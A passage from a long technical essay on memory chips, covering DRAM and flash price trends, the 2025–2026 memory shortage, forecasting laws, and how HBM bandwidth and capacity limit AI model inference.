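But demand cannot be the whole explanation, because no manufacturer could have built the extrapolated device for anything like $400. At the density of Kioxia's 2018 flash, 160,000 gigabytes would have needed 0.2 square metres of silicon, the area of three wafers. On the densest hard disks of 2016, it would have needed about 0.6 square metres of recording surface. Saturated demand explains why pocket storage stayed near 160 gigabytes when it could have grown at a moderate pace, but yearly doubling would have ended soon even if demand had kept growing.

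Brooks applies his third reason to progress in AI. He is less careful about memory, writing that Moore's law produced chips with four times as much memory every two years. That was true of flash in Hwang's time, but according to Ma and Patterson, DRAM took three to six years to quadruple even before its growth slowed.

Demand for pocket storage later recovered, presumably because photographs and video need much more space than music. In 2025 Apple introduced a phone with 2 terabytes, eight times the maximum of 2017. That is a doubling every 32 months, close to the rate at which flash density was growing. But the phone cost about $2,000, five times the price in Brooks's series.

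## Price per bit and what drives it down

Higher density makes memory cheaper only if a denser wafer does not cost proportionally more to process. A manufacturer's cost per bit is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working bits on it, and the seller adds a margin:

price per bit = (wafer cost / good bits per wafer) + margin

good bits per wafer = bit density × usable wafer area × yield.

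Manufacturers have used 300-millimetre wafers for more than twenty years, so the usable area hardly changes. The cost of making a bit therefore depends on density, yield and the cost of the wafer. If a wafer costs $3,000 and holds 3,000 gigabytes of working memory, each gigabyte costs $1 to make. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any starting point.

| Change | Wafer cost | Good gigabytes | Cost per gigabyte |
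|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | 3,000 | $1.00 |
| Density rises 20% | $3,000 | 3,600 | $0.83 |
| Density and wafer cost both rise 20% | $3,600 | 3,600 | $1.00 |
| The same, and yield falls from 90% to 80% | $3,600 | 3,200 | $1.13 |

In the third row, the chip is 20% denser but the customer pays the same per bit. If density and wafer cost both rose 20% a year for a decade, the chip would end up about six times as dense and a bit would still cost the same. Dayo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in DRAM, where new processes still shrink the cell but no longer make it cheaper, because etching tall capacitors and building transistors that barely leak is so expensive.

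Density and price had already parted once, while density was still growing fast. Tuomi quotes a price index for memory chips that the economist Bruce Grimm constructed:

| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1979 | 41% | 16 months |
| 1980–1985 | 37% | 18 months |
| 1986–1991 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1991–1996 | 19% | 39 months |

Between the 1-megabit chip of 1987 and the 16-megabit chip of 1992, capacity per die doubled every 15 months, yet prices took more than three years to halve. Chip makers had built far too many factories by 1984, and prices collapsed, so the late 1980s began from an unusually low level, which may partly explain the slow decline.

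### Six decades of falling prices

The longest record is in *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, by the research group AI Impacts. It uses prices that John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, collected for 1957 to 2018, and adjusts them for inflation. On average, the price of a gigabyte fell by 36% a year, which halves it about every 1.5 years and divides it by ten about every five. A second series, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, covers 1991 to 2019 and shows a fall of 33% a year, with a halving time of 1.7 years.

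These averages agree well with the growth in capacity per die, which doubled every 18.6 months from 1971 to 2002. But density cannot explain all of McCallum's series, because its early entries are not DRAM. The 1957 price is for a transistor circuit that stored a single byte and cost $392, or $411 billion per gigabyte. The 1960 price is for magnetic core memory, made of tiny rings threaded on wires, at $5 a byte. This change of technology cut the price 78-fold in three years. From then until the 1974 entry, for an IBM computer with chip memory, the price fell only 17-fold, halving about every three and a half years. The Objective Analysis series is better evidence for DRAM, and its rate of decline is only slightly lower.

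Prices in both series fall much more slowly after 2010. AI Impacts puts the later decline at 15% a year for McCallum's prices and 12% a year for the other series, so prices halve every 4.3 and 5.4 years respectively.

### What "flat for over a decade" means

Dayo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the cost per byte of DRAM "has been flat for over a decade". Shim, Mohr and Levis (2026), in *The Kernel's Write*, say the same of the cost per bit and attribute this to technology rather than the market. Levis is an author of both papers, so these are hardly independent judgements. But Ma and Patterson report that the price per gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of DRAM, fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025.

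McCallum's price list, which Ma and Patterson reprint with later additions, shows how both descriptions arose. By chance, it has several listings at the same price:

| Date | Memory for $49.99 | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 8 gigabytes | $6.25 |
| April 2016 | 16 gigabytes | $3.12 |
| April 2022 | 16 gigabytes, plus 99 cents for shipping | $3.19 |
| April 2025 | 32 gigabytes | $1.56 |

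The price per bit can fairly be described as flat from 2016 to 2022. Over the full decade to April 2025, it fell by three-quarters before adjusting for inflation, so "flat" is too strong if it refers to what buyers paid. It is still much closer to the truth than the old trend of a 36% annual decline, which would have cut the price by almost 99% over the decade.

The figure of 0.54 depends on the dates chosen. It matches the ratio between two listings for 32 gigabytes, one at $92.99 in January 2022 and one at $49.99 in April 2025. Starting in April 2016 instead would give 0.5, but over nine years. The listings also differ in brand and speed, and the older ones are for DDR3, the generation before DDR4.

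Price also differs from manufacturing cost. In December 2017, 16 gigabytes sold for $115.99, and in July 2019 for $44.99. No improvement in manufacturing cuts costs by 61% in 19 months, so most of that fall must have come from lower profit margins. The same may be true of part of the drop after 2022, since the largest memory makers reported heavy losses in 2023. Retail prices can therefore halve while manufacturing costs hardly change, at least for a few years.

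HBM, the stacked DRAM beside AI processors, became more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte was 1.35 times as high in 2025 as in 2023, a rise of 16% a year. They explain that manufacturing and packaging become harder as stacks gain more dies and the dies become denser. The price per unit of bandwidth rose by the same factor, so buyers were not simply paying for faster memory. The data come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 value was presumably a forecast.

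### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The listing for April 2025 was close to the bottom of the market. By September 2026, memory cost several times as much. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, compared average retail prices with those of September 2025:

| Product | Rise in a year | Multiple of the earlier price |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 memory, 32 gigabytes | 363% | 4.6 |
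| DDR4 memory, 32 gigabytes | 294% | 3.9 |
| Solid-state drive, 2 terabytes, older SATA connection | 183% | 2.8 |
| Solid-state drive, 2 terabytes, faster NVMe connection | 137% | 2.4 |

Flash prices more than doubled but rose less than DRAM prices. A 64-gigabyte kit of fast DDR5 went from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400, or $20 to $22 a gigabyte. That price per gigabyte is at least twice the highest in McCallum's listings from September 2013 onwards. By this measure, the shortage reversed more than a decade of falling prices in one year.

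According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the market research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. Revenue per unit of memory therefore rose about 4.5-fold (4.69 / 1.04). Some of that increase reflects a shift towards more expensive products, but the chips themselves had not changed, so most of it must be margin. If a maker's margin was 40% and its costs per unit stayed the same, a 4.5-fold price increase would raise its margin to 87%.

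Demand from AI data centres caused the shortage. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* reports TrendForce figures that put DRAM revenue at $155 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $97 billion in the first, although the number of bits shipped grew only modestly. Makers directed most of their new capacity to servers, and their stocks were at historic lows. Older memory also became scarce because the large makers were moving to newer processes. Nanya and Winbond, two smaller Taiwanese companies that still sell DDR3 and DDR4, increased their revenue by 68% and 76% in the same quarter.

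Phone and computer makers are losing out on memory supply. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that memory manufacturers keep moving capacity from phones to servers even as phone production shrinks. Computer brands keep buying despite weak sales because they expect even less memory to be available to them in 2027.

The price rises slowed towards the end of 2026. Shim and colleagues report that mainstream memory modules roughly doubled in price in the first quarter. For the fourth quarter, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that contract prices, which large customers negotiate with the makers, would rise 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20% for flash. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), from 1 December, repeats the DRAM forecast and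 gives 15 to 20% when HBM is included. It attributes the slowdown partly to long-term agreements that cap the price of nearly half of all purchases.

A basic DRAM chip of the kind found in laptops reached $27.50 in October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Rojas calls this the nineteenth monthly record in a row. That streak would have started in April 2025, when memory prices were near their lowest, so it probably consists of monthly increases rather than records.

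Forecasters disagree about when the shortage will end, but few expect prices to return to their old level soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce estimates prices will rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Together, these rises would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year before. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

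Buyers who are supplied last are more pessimistic. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys chips and sells memory modules, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and does not expect supply to match demand before late 2028. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), industry sources say that supply from the leading makers will shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects the makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the supply that remains for customers outside the large data centres.

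For those data centres, memory has become the main expense. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and forecast that total spending would rise by half in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9%. The forecast may prove too high, but it shows how the price per bit can limit computing capacity even while chips improve.

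The shortage has also made the price contrast between HBM and ordinary DRAM less clear. TrendForce gives a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte) in 2027 for HBM4, the newest generation. The bottom of that range is not far above the retail price of fast DDR5 in September 2026. Ma and Patterson believe that HBM will keep getting more expensive and ordinary DRAM cheaper once the surge is over. That is plausible for HBM, which has a clear technical reason to cost more, but for ordinary DRAM the price decline would require manufacturing costs to fall again, which Dayo and colleagues doubt.

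### Falling with time or with output

A forecaster who wants to extend the old price trend needs to know what kept it going. Moore's law, in the general form that economists apply to any technology, makes cost fall exponentially with time:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt),

where C₀ is the initial cost and m the rate of decline. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units that an industry has ever produced:

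C = B × x^(−w).

B and w are constants, and each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things, so time alone doesn't lower the cost, and improvement stops if production stops.

The two rules are hard to tell apart when production itself grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative output is x = x₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives a cost that falls exponentially with time, at the rate

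m = w × g.

The two rules give different predictions when growth in output changes. Suppose cumulative output doubles every year and the price falls by 36% a year, so that g is 0.69, m is 0.45 and w is 0.64. If growth in cumulative output then slows to 20% a year, Moore's rule still predicts a fall of 36% a year. Wright's predicts 11%, close to the rates that AI Impacts found after 2010. The output figures are invented, so the match is not evidence about DRAM, but the example shows that slower growth in sales could produce a plateau of about the size observed.

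Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules on 62 technologies, including DRAM, transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. For each technology, they had between 10 and 39 years of annual data on production and inflation-adjusted cost or price. For every possible pair of dates, they fitted each rule to the data available by the earlier date and used it to forecast the cost at the later one. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

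The study tested Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based only on annual production, and two combinations of these rules. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's came close behind, though the gap widened at long horizons. The rule based on annual production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that learning matters as well as the savings from large-scale production. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison.

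Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues point out that telling them apart would take enough examples in which production does *not* grow exponentially, and their database has too few. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, with Wright's law again only slightly better. Even if Wright's law had clearly won, that would not show that higher output causes prices to fall, since lower prices also lead people to buy more.

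The study shows that exponential improvement also occurs outside computing. Beer production follows the same kind of curve, but more slowly. Forecasts based on these curves can miss by a wide margin. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so after two decades an error of a factor of five in either direction would be within the expected range.

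Solar prices had been rising at the time of that forecast because materials had become expensive, and industry experts correctly expected the rise to be temporary. The 2026 rise in memory prices may also be temporary. The slow decline in memory prices between 2010 and 2025 is much stronger evidence that the old trend has ended, because it lasted through several rises and falls in the market.

### The research behind each doubling

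Time and output are both proxies for the work people do. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that sustaining the doubling of chip density described by Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

They define research productivity as

growth rate / effective number of researchers.

An industry's effective number of researchers is its research spending divided by the typical pay of a highly educated worker. In their working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. They assumed that transistors per chip grew at a constant 35% a year, the continuous equivalent of doubling every two years. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold,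 or 6.8% a year, and halved about every ten years.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Electronics conglomerates work on many things besides chips, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of their research was relevant. Their industry-wide estimates range from an 8-fold to a 26-fold decline. For Intel alone they estimate a 347-fold decline, but this mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. The estimates are also a limited guide to memory, because they include memory makers' research spending but measure growth in transistors per processor chip, not bits per area.

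Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It argues that chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that doubling the density again takes about 25 times as many people as the first doubling did. Researchers look far more productive than before when measured by the number of transistors they add. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many as one in 1971.

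The objection is fair, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it when they write that a more accurate title might be about whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. That is the relevant question for anyone who forecasts continued doubling. The doubling time stayed constant only because research effort doubled roughly every decade, and companies can pay for that only if chip sales keep growing.

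### Factories and roadmaps

Factories have become more expensive too. *The real cost of sequencing*, a genetics paper that draws comparisons with the chip industry, describes Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Whether this makes memory more expensive depends on how fast the factory's output grows. Over twelve years, the cost of a new factory rises eightfold. If it processes the same number of wafers as its predecessor and the bits on each wafer double every 18 months, output rises 256-fold and the factory cost per bit falls to a thirty-second of its earlier level. If the bits on each wafer grow by 20% a year, output rises about ninefold and the factory cost per bit barely falls. Slower growth in density can therefore cause prices to level off, even if factory costs rise no faster than before.

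Rock's law overstates the rise in chip factory costs over long periods. In the mid-1980s Intel had a 1-megabit DRAM ready but estimated that it would need $400 million for new facilities to become a significant supplier. If that cost had doubled every four years, it would have reached about $410 billion by the mid-2020s. The most expensive new factories cost tens of billions of dollars, which implies a doubling time of six or seven years.

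Even so, costs on this scale drive companies out. Intel had led the DRAM market for years, but it decided not to invest and left the business "with nobody making money", as Gordon Moore recalled in an interview that Tuomi quotes. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earned 88% of all DRAM revenue, according to Evertiq. Buyers therefore have little choice when all three prefer to serve data centres.

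Many writers believe that Moore's law held despite these costs because the industry treated it as a target. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, describes how the law's regularity coordinated the whole industry and how the law became the baseline assumption of the official roadmap, a shared fifteen-year plan. Such a plan is useful because a new generation of chips needs lithography machines, materials and design software from different companies at the same time. A company that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule also has a strong reason not to fall behind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* likewise argues that the law was not inevitable and that engineers made it come true by working towards it.

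Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove anything. In his account, chips improved quickly because for decades the industry could sell almost everything it could make, and progress faltered when it no longer could. Customers overestimated their needs in 1983 and 1984, and demand turned out to be about a third of what they had predicted. Intel closed about a dozen factories and cut a third of its workforce. Mollick is also sceptical, and finds that the law's record does not fit well with the praise it receives as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

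Tuomi goes too far if he means that shared targets had no effect, since a schedule can help suppliers coordinate even when they miss it. But the roadmap supports his doubt about how binding the law was. Its 2001 edition defined Moore's law as a doubling of components per chip every 18 months and said that the industry would stay on the trend, but its near-term processor forecasts used a doubling every three years. Its forecasts extended to 2016, and DRAM makers fell behind the 18-month pace long before then.

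## Memory size, memory speed and arithmetic in AI chips

Cheaper memory adds computing capacity only if the rest of the machine keeps up. An AI processor has at least three capacities: its rate of arithmetic in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the amount of memory attached to it, and its bandwidth, or how much data it can move between memory and processor per second. These have grown at different rates. Which one matters most depends on the job. For example, faster arithmetic often doesn't help when a language model writes text for one person.

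### The memory wall

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995 for the point at which a processor spends its time waiting for data. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) retells their argument. Suppose a processor completes one operation per clock cycle, finds 80% of its data in its cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If a fetch takes more than five cycles, fetching alone takes more than one cycle per operation on average (0.2 × 5 = 1). Beyond that point, faster arithmetic doesn't finish the program sooner.

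Wulf and McKee expected the problem to get worse, because processors and DRAM were both speeding up exponentially but at different rates. If arithmetic speed doubles every T₁ years and bandwidth every T₂ years, the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth grows by a factor of 2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂) in t years, which is also exponential.

Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic of NVIDIA's graphics processors, the most common AI chips, became 80 times as fast between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Arithmetic speed therefore doubled about every 1.6 years (10 × ln 2 / ln 80), and bandwidth about every 2.4 years (10 × ln 2 / ln 17). By 2022 a processor could do 4.7 times as many operations for each byte it received as in 2012.

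AI, however, rarely uses 64-bit numbers. Language models work well with 16-, 8- or even 4-bit numbers, which need less memory and circuitry. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists 16-bit rates for recent chips. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second and has a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second. The B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second, with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. Gholami and colleagues cover about 20 years from 1998 and include the links between processors. The table shows all three comparisons in that order.

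| Quantity | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA processors | 2012–2022 | 80 times | 1.6 years |
| Memory bandwidth, NVIDIA processors | 2012–2022 | 17 times | 2.4 years |
| 16-bit arithmetic, A100 to B200 | 2020–2024 | 7.2 times | 1.4 years |
| Memory bandwidth, A100 to B200 | 2020–2024 | 4 times | 2 years |
| Peak arithmetic, AI server hardware | 20 years | 60,000 times | 1.3 years |
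| DRAM bandwidth | 20 years | 100 times | 3 years |
| Links between processors | 20 years | 30 times | 4.1 years |

Part of the 60,000-fold rise in peak arithmetic comes from using numbers with fewer bits. Gholami and colleagues credit the move to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold gain. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of 6,000, which gives a doubling time of 1.6 years, the same as for 64-bit arithmetic.

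Some of the recent growth also comes from using more silicon. The B200 has two large dies, while its predecessor, the H100 of 2022, has one. Per die, the B200's 16-bit arithmetic is only about 14% faster.

The gap has not widened steadily either. The A100 can do 156 operations at 16-bit precision per byte of memory bandwidth, the H100 about 296, and the B200 about 281. The H200, which came between the H100 and the B200, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth, so its figure is only 206. NVIDIA could sell the H200 as an upgrade because memory was limiting the H100's performance. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing, and Rubin, NVIDIA's processor for 2026, is consistent with that. NVIDIA announced that Rubin would have 3.5 to 5 times Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic speed, depending on the task, but only 2.75 times the B200's bandwidth.

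### How HBM buys speed

Bandwidth depends on the number of data connections and the speed of each one. Ordinary DRAM sits on modules that plug into a circuit board, where there is little room for wires, and a DDR5 module has only 288 pins. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses a stack of DRAM dies inside the processor's own package, with 1,024 connections per stack in older generations and 2,048 in HBM4. At 8 gigabits a second per connection, an HBM4 stack delivers

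2,048 × 8 / 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second.

Moving data a shorter distance also takes less energy. Dayo and colleagues estimate that moving a bit from a DDR module takes about five times as much energy as moving it from HBM, and about 2,000 times as much as moving it within a die.

Dayo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per core has stagnated since 2018 in server processors that rely on ordinary memory modules. Manufacturers raised the number of modules per processor from 8 to 12 and made each module faster, but the number of cores grew at least as quickly.

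HBM costs more per bit than ordinary DRAM even though its memory cells are much the same. Signals travel up and down the stack through vertical wires in the silicon, and Patel and colleagues put the number of wires at more than 1,200. The wires take up so much area that an HBM die is about twice the size of a standard die with the same capacity. A wafer therefore holds about half as many bits, which roughly doubles the cost per bit before the cost of stacking is added.

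Stacking adds further losses, because one bad die or joint can spoil the whole stack. This makes taller stacks harder to make cheaply. In a hypothetical case where each die and its connections had a 98% chance of working and repair was impossible, 85% of eight-die stacks would work but only 72% of sixteen-die stacks. In 2024, HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5.

### Where the extra gigabytes came from

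The memory attached to one AI processor has grown much faster than the memory on one die. The table shows this for NVIDIA's main products. The figures for the A100 to the B200 come from Patel and Singh, and those for the V100 and Rubin are NVIDIA's published specifications. The number of dies per stack follows from the total memory, the number of stacks and the capacity of the dies available at the time.

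| Processor | Year | Stacks | Dies per stack | Gigabytes per die | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s |
| A100 | 2020 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 2024 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2024 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 2026 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

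Other companies' chips are in the same range. Google's Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 7.4 terabytes a second, and Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes and 4.9 terabytes a second. Schilling (2026) reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that Rubin appeared for the first time in September in MLPerf Inference, an industry test of how fast hardware runs AI models.

From the V100 to Rubin, memory per processor rose 18-fold, doubling every 2.2 years. That factor splits neatly:

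18 = 3 (capacity per die) × 3 (dies per stack) × 2 (stacks per processor).

Capacity per die supplied 1.6 of the 4.2 doublings in memory per processor, or 38%, and some of that may come from larger dies instead of denser ones. Capacity per die doubled only every 5.7 years. If NVIDIA had kept the V100's four stacks of four dies, a 2026 processor would have 48 gigabytes. Most of the growth in memory per processor came from adding more dies, so that growth alone doesn't show that Moore's law still holds for memory.

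Bandwidth rose 24-fold over the same nine years, doubling about every two years. The increase came from twice as many stacks, each with twice as many connections, and each connection carrying data about six times as fast. Denser cells did not contribute directly.

Manufacturers can't keep adding dies to each stack at this rate for long. Li and colleagues read the HBM roadmap as ending at about 20 dies per stack because of packaging complexity and cost. Going from 12 dies to 20 would be less than one doubling. The stacks also have to sit along the edges of the processor, where the connections are, so adding more stacks requires a larger processor.

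In principle, HBM4 allows 16 dies of 4 gigabytes each in a stack, which would give Rubin 512 gigabytes. But Jung, Min and Kim (2026), in *NOVA*, point out that capacity per stack has stayed the same from HBM3E to HBM4, although the manufacturing process moved from the 1a generation to 1c. The denser process has probably helped make room for twice as many connections.

### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and it uses them to calculate each new token. When the model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together. The processor fetches a parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can process the prompt, rather than memory bandwidth.

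Writing is different because each token depends on the one before, so the model has to finish one token before starting the next. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has to read them all again each time.

Gholami and colleagues measured the effect by running two small models of nearly the same design on an Intel processor. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time. Both needed about the same number of operations for texts of the same length, but GPT-2 took far longer because it had to move much more data.

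A simple bound, which engineers call the roofline model, describes both cases. If arithmetic and memory transfers can overlap, the time for one step is at least the larger of

bytes read / bandwidth and operations / arithmetic rate.

Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each, on a processor with eight HBM4 stacks at 2,048 gigabytes a second. The combined bandwidth is 16,384 gigabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes 100 / 16,384 seconds, or 6.1 milliseconds. The processor can therefore write at most

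16,384 / 100 ≈ 164 tokens per second

for one user. The arithmetic takes hardly any time. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 200 billion operations. If the processor performs 10 quadrillion a second, about twice the 8-bit rate of Google's Ironwood, it finishes them in 0.02 milliseconds and then waits for memory more than 99% of the time.

Doubling the arithmetic rate cuts the arithmetic time from 0.02 milliseconds to 0.01, but the limit stays at 164 tokens a second. Doubling the memory's size without making it faster also leaves the limit unchanged. Doubling the bandwidth raises it to 328 tokens a second. NVIDIA announced a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, whose memory connections each run faster than 8 gigabits a second. The limit at that bandwidth is 220 tokens a second. Actual speeds are lower because the chip also has to read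 the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far.

### How batching changes the limit

Serving many users at once makes much better use of each read, because the processor applies each parameter it fetches to one token for every user in the batch before fetching the next parameter. Reading all the parameters still takes 6.1 milliseconds, so no user gets more than 164 tokens a second, but the total rises with the number of users. In the example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 305 users, when the processor would produce 50,000 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic would increase the total only beyond that point.

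Few processors get that far with long conversations, because memory fills up first. For every token in the conversation, the model stores intermediate results known as the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

The heads are parallel parts of the model that draw information from earlier text. The 2 is there because each head stores a key and a value. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each token of conversation takes about 0.33 megabytes. Patel and Singh give the total as 1.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for about 128,000.

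Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has a cache of the same design and runs on a processor with 288 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up 100 gigabytes, leaving 188 for the users' caches. The processor must read all of these caches, as well as the parameters, at every step.

| Length of each conversation | Users who fit | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
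| About 4,000 tokens | 140 | 57 | 8,000 |
| About 128,000 tokens | 4 | 60 | 240 |

With the same arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth, the processor produces 33 times as much text with short conversations as with long ones. At a million tokens, a single user's cache would need more than 300 gigabytes and wouldn't fit in the processor's memory.

Such long inputs are no longer unusual. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long, multi-step tasks by AI agents now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services, and their benchmark uses contexts of a million tokens. In the benchmark's tasks, more than 95% of the cached data an agent needs is already stored from earlier steps. Keeping this data saves the arithmetic of reprocessing the same text but requires more memory.

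Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. Llama 2 7B keeps separate keys and values for each of its 32 heads. In the similarly sized Llama 3 8B, groups of heads share them, so the cache needs a quarter of the space. DeepSeek compresses keys and values further, making the cache about ten times smaller than in the original design.

### Sparse models and smaller numbers

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the common design, called a mixture of experts, each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters, all of which have to be in memory, but it uses only 12.9 billion per token. For a single user, it has to read only about 28% of its parameters per token, so it can write 3.6 times as fast as a dense model of the same total size.

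Sparsity reduces the benefit of batching, because different users' tokens go to different experts. With 64 users and 2 of 8 experts used per token, each expert handles an average of 64 × 2/8 = 16 tokens each time its weights are read. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses 6 of 128 experts per token, so each expert averages only 3 tokens. Jung and colleagues report about 20 and 3 operations per byte for these two models, which agrees well with this estimate.

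If the router spread tokens evenly at random, a given Nemotron expert would stay idle in one step with probability (122/128)^64, or about 5%. The processor would therefore read about 95% of the experts, losing nearly all of the bandwidth saving available with a single user. Real routing is uneven, with the most popular tenth of experts each handling about five times as many tokens as the others, so a few more experts probably stay idle. Experts also make up over 85% of the memory that this model and its larger sibling need. Sparse models reliably reduce arithmetic, but they only sometimes reduce memory bandwidth use and never reduce the memory capacity needed.

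Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces the demands on memory size, memory speed and arithmetic. Storing the example model's parameters in four bits instead of eight halves the data to read and raises the limit for one user from 164 to 328 tokens a second. It also frees 50 gigabytes for caches. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress parameters to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. But going from 16 bits to 4 gives only two doublings, and Gholami and colleagues describe compression below four bits as much harder.

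Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass, so it reads its parameters once for several tokens. The gain depends on how many predictions are right.

Operators can also spread a model over several processors and add up their bandwidths. Groq's SRAM-based chips are an extreme case, each with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes a second but only 230 megabytes of memory. According to Patel and Singh, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 576 of these chips and then generates around 300 tokens a second for each user. If the model could fit on a single chip, that chip's bandwidth would allow more than 500 tokens a second, even at two bytes per parameter. The main limit is therefore no longer bandwidth but presumably the delay in passing data between hundreds of chips.

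For these reasons, the world's capacity to run AI models need not grow at the same rate as its capacity for arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates total memory bandwidth by multiplying the number of AI chips sold by the bandwidth of each. It puts the total for chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes a second, growing 4.1-fold a year. Most of that growth has to come from selling more chips, since bandwidth per chip takes about two years to double.

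Epoch AI has also built an index of how well chips run models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOPS (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A count of FLOPS therefore understated the growth in useful capacity that year, although the memory wall might lead one to expect the opposite. The memory wall limits how much useful work a given chip gets from each operation, but the industry can respond by buying chips with more memory and faster links.

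### High-bandwidth flash

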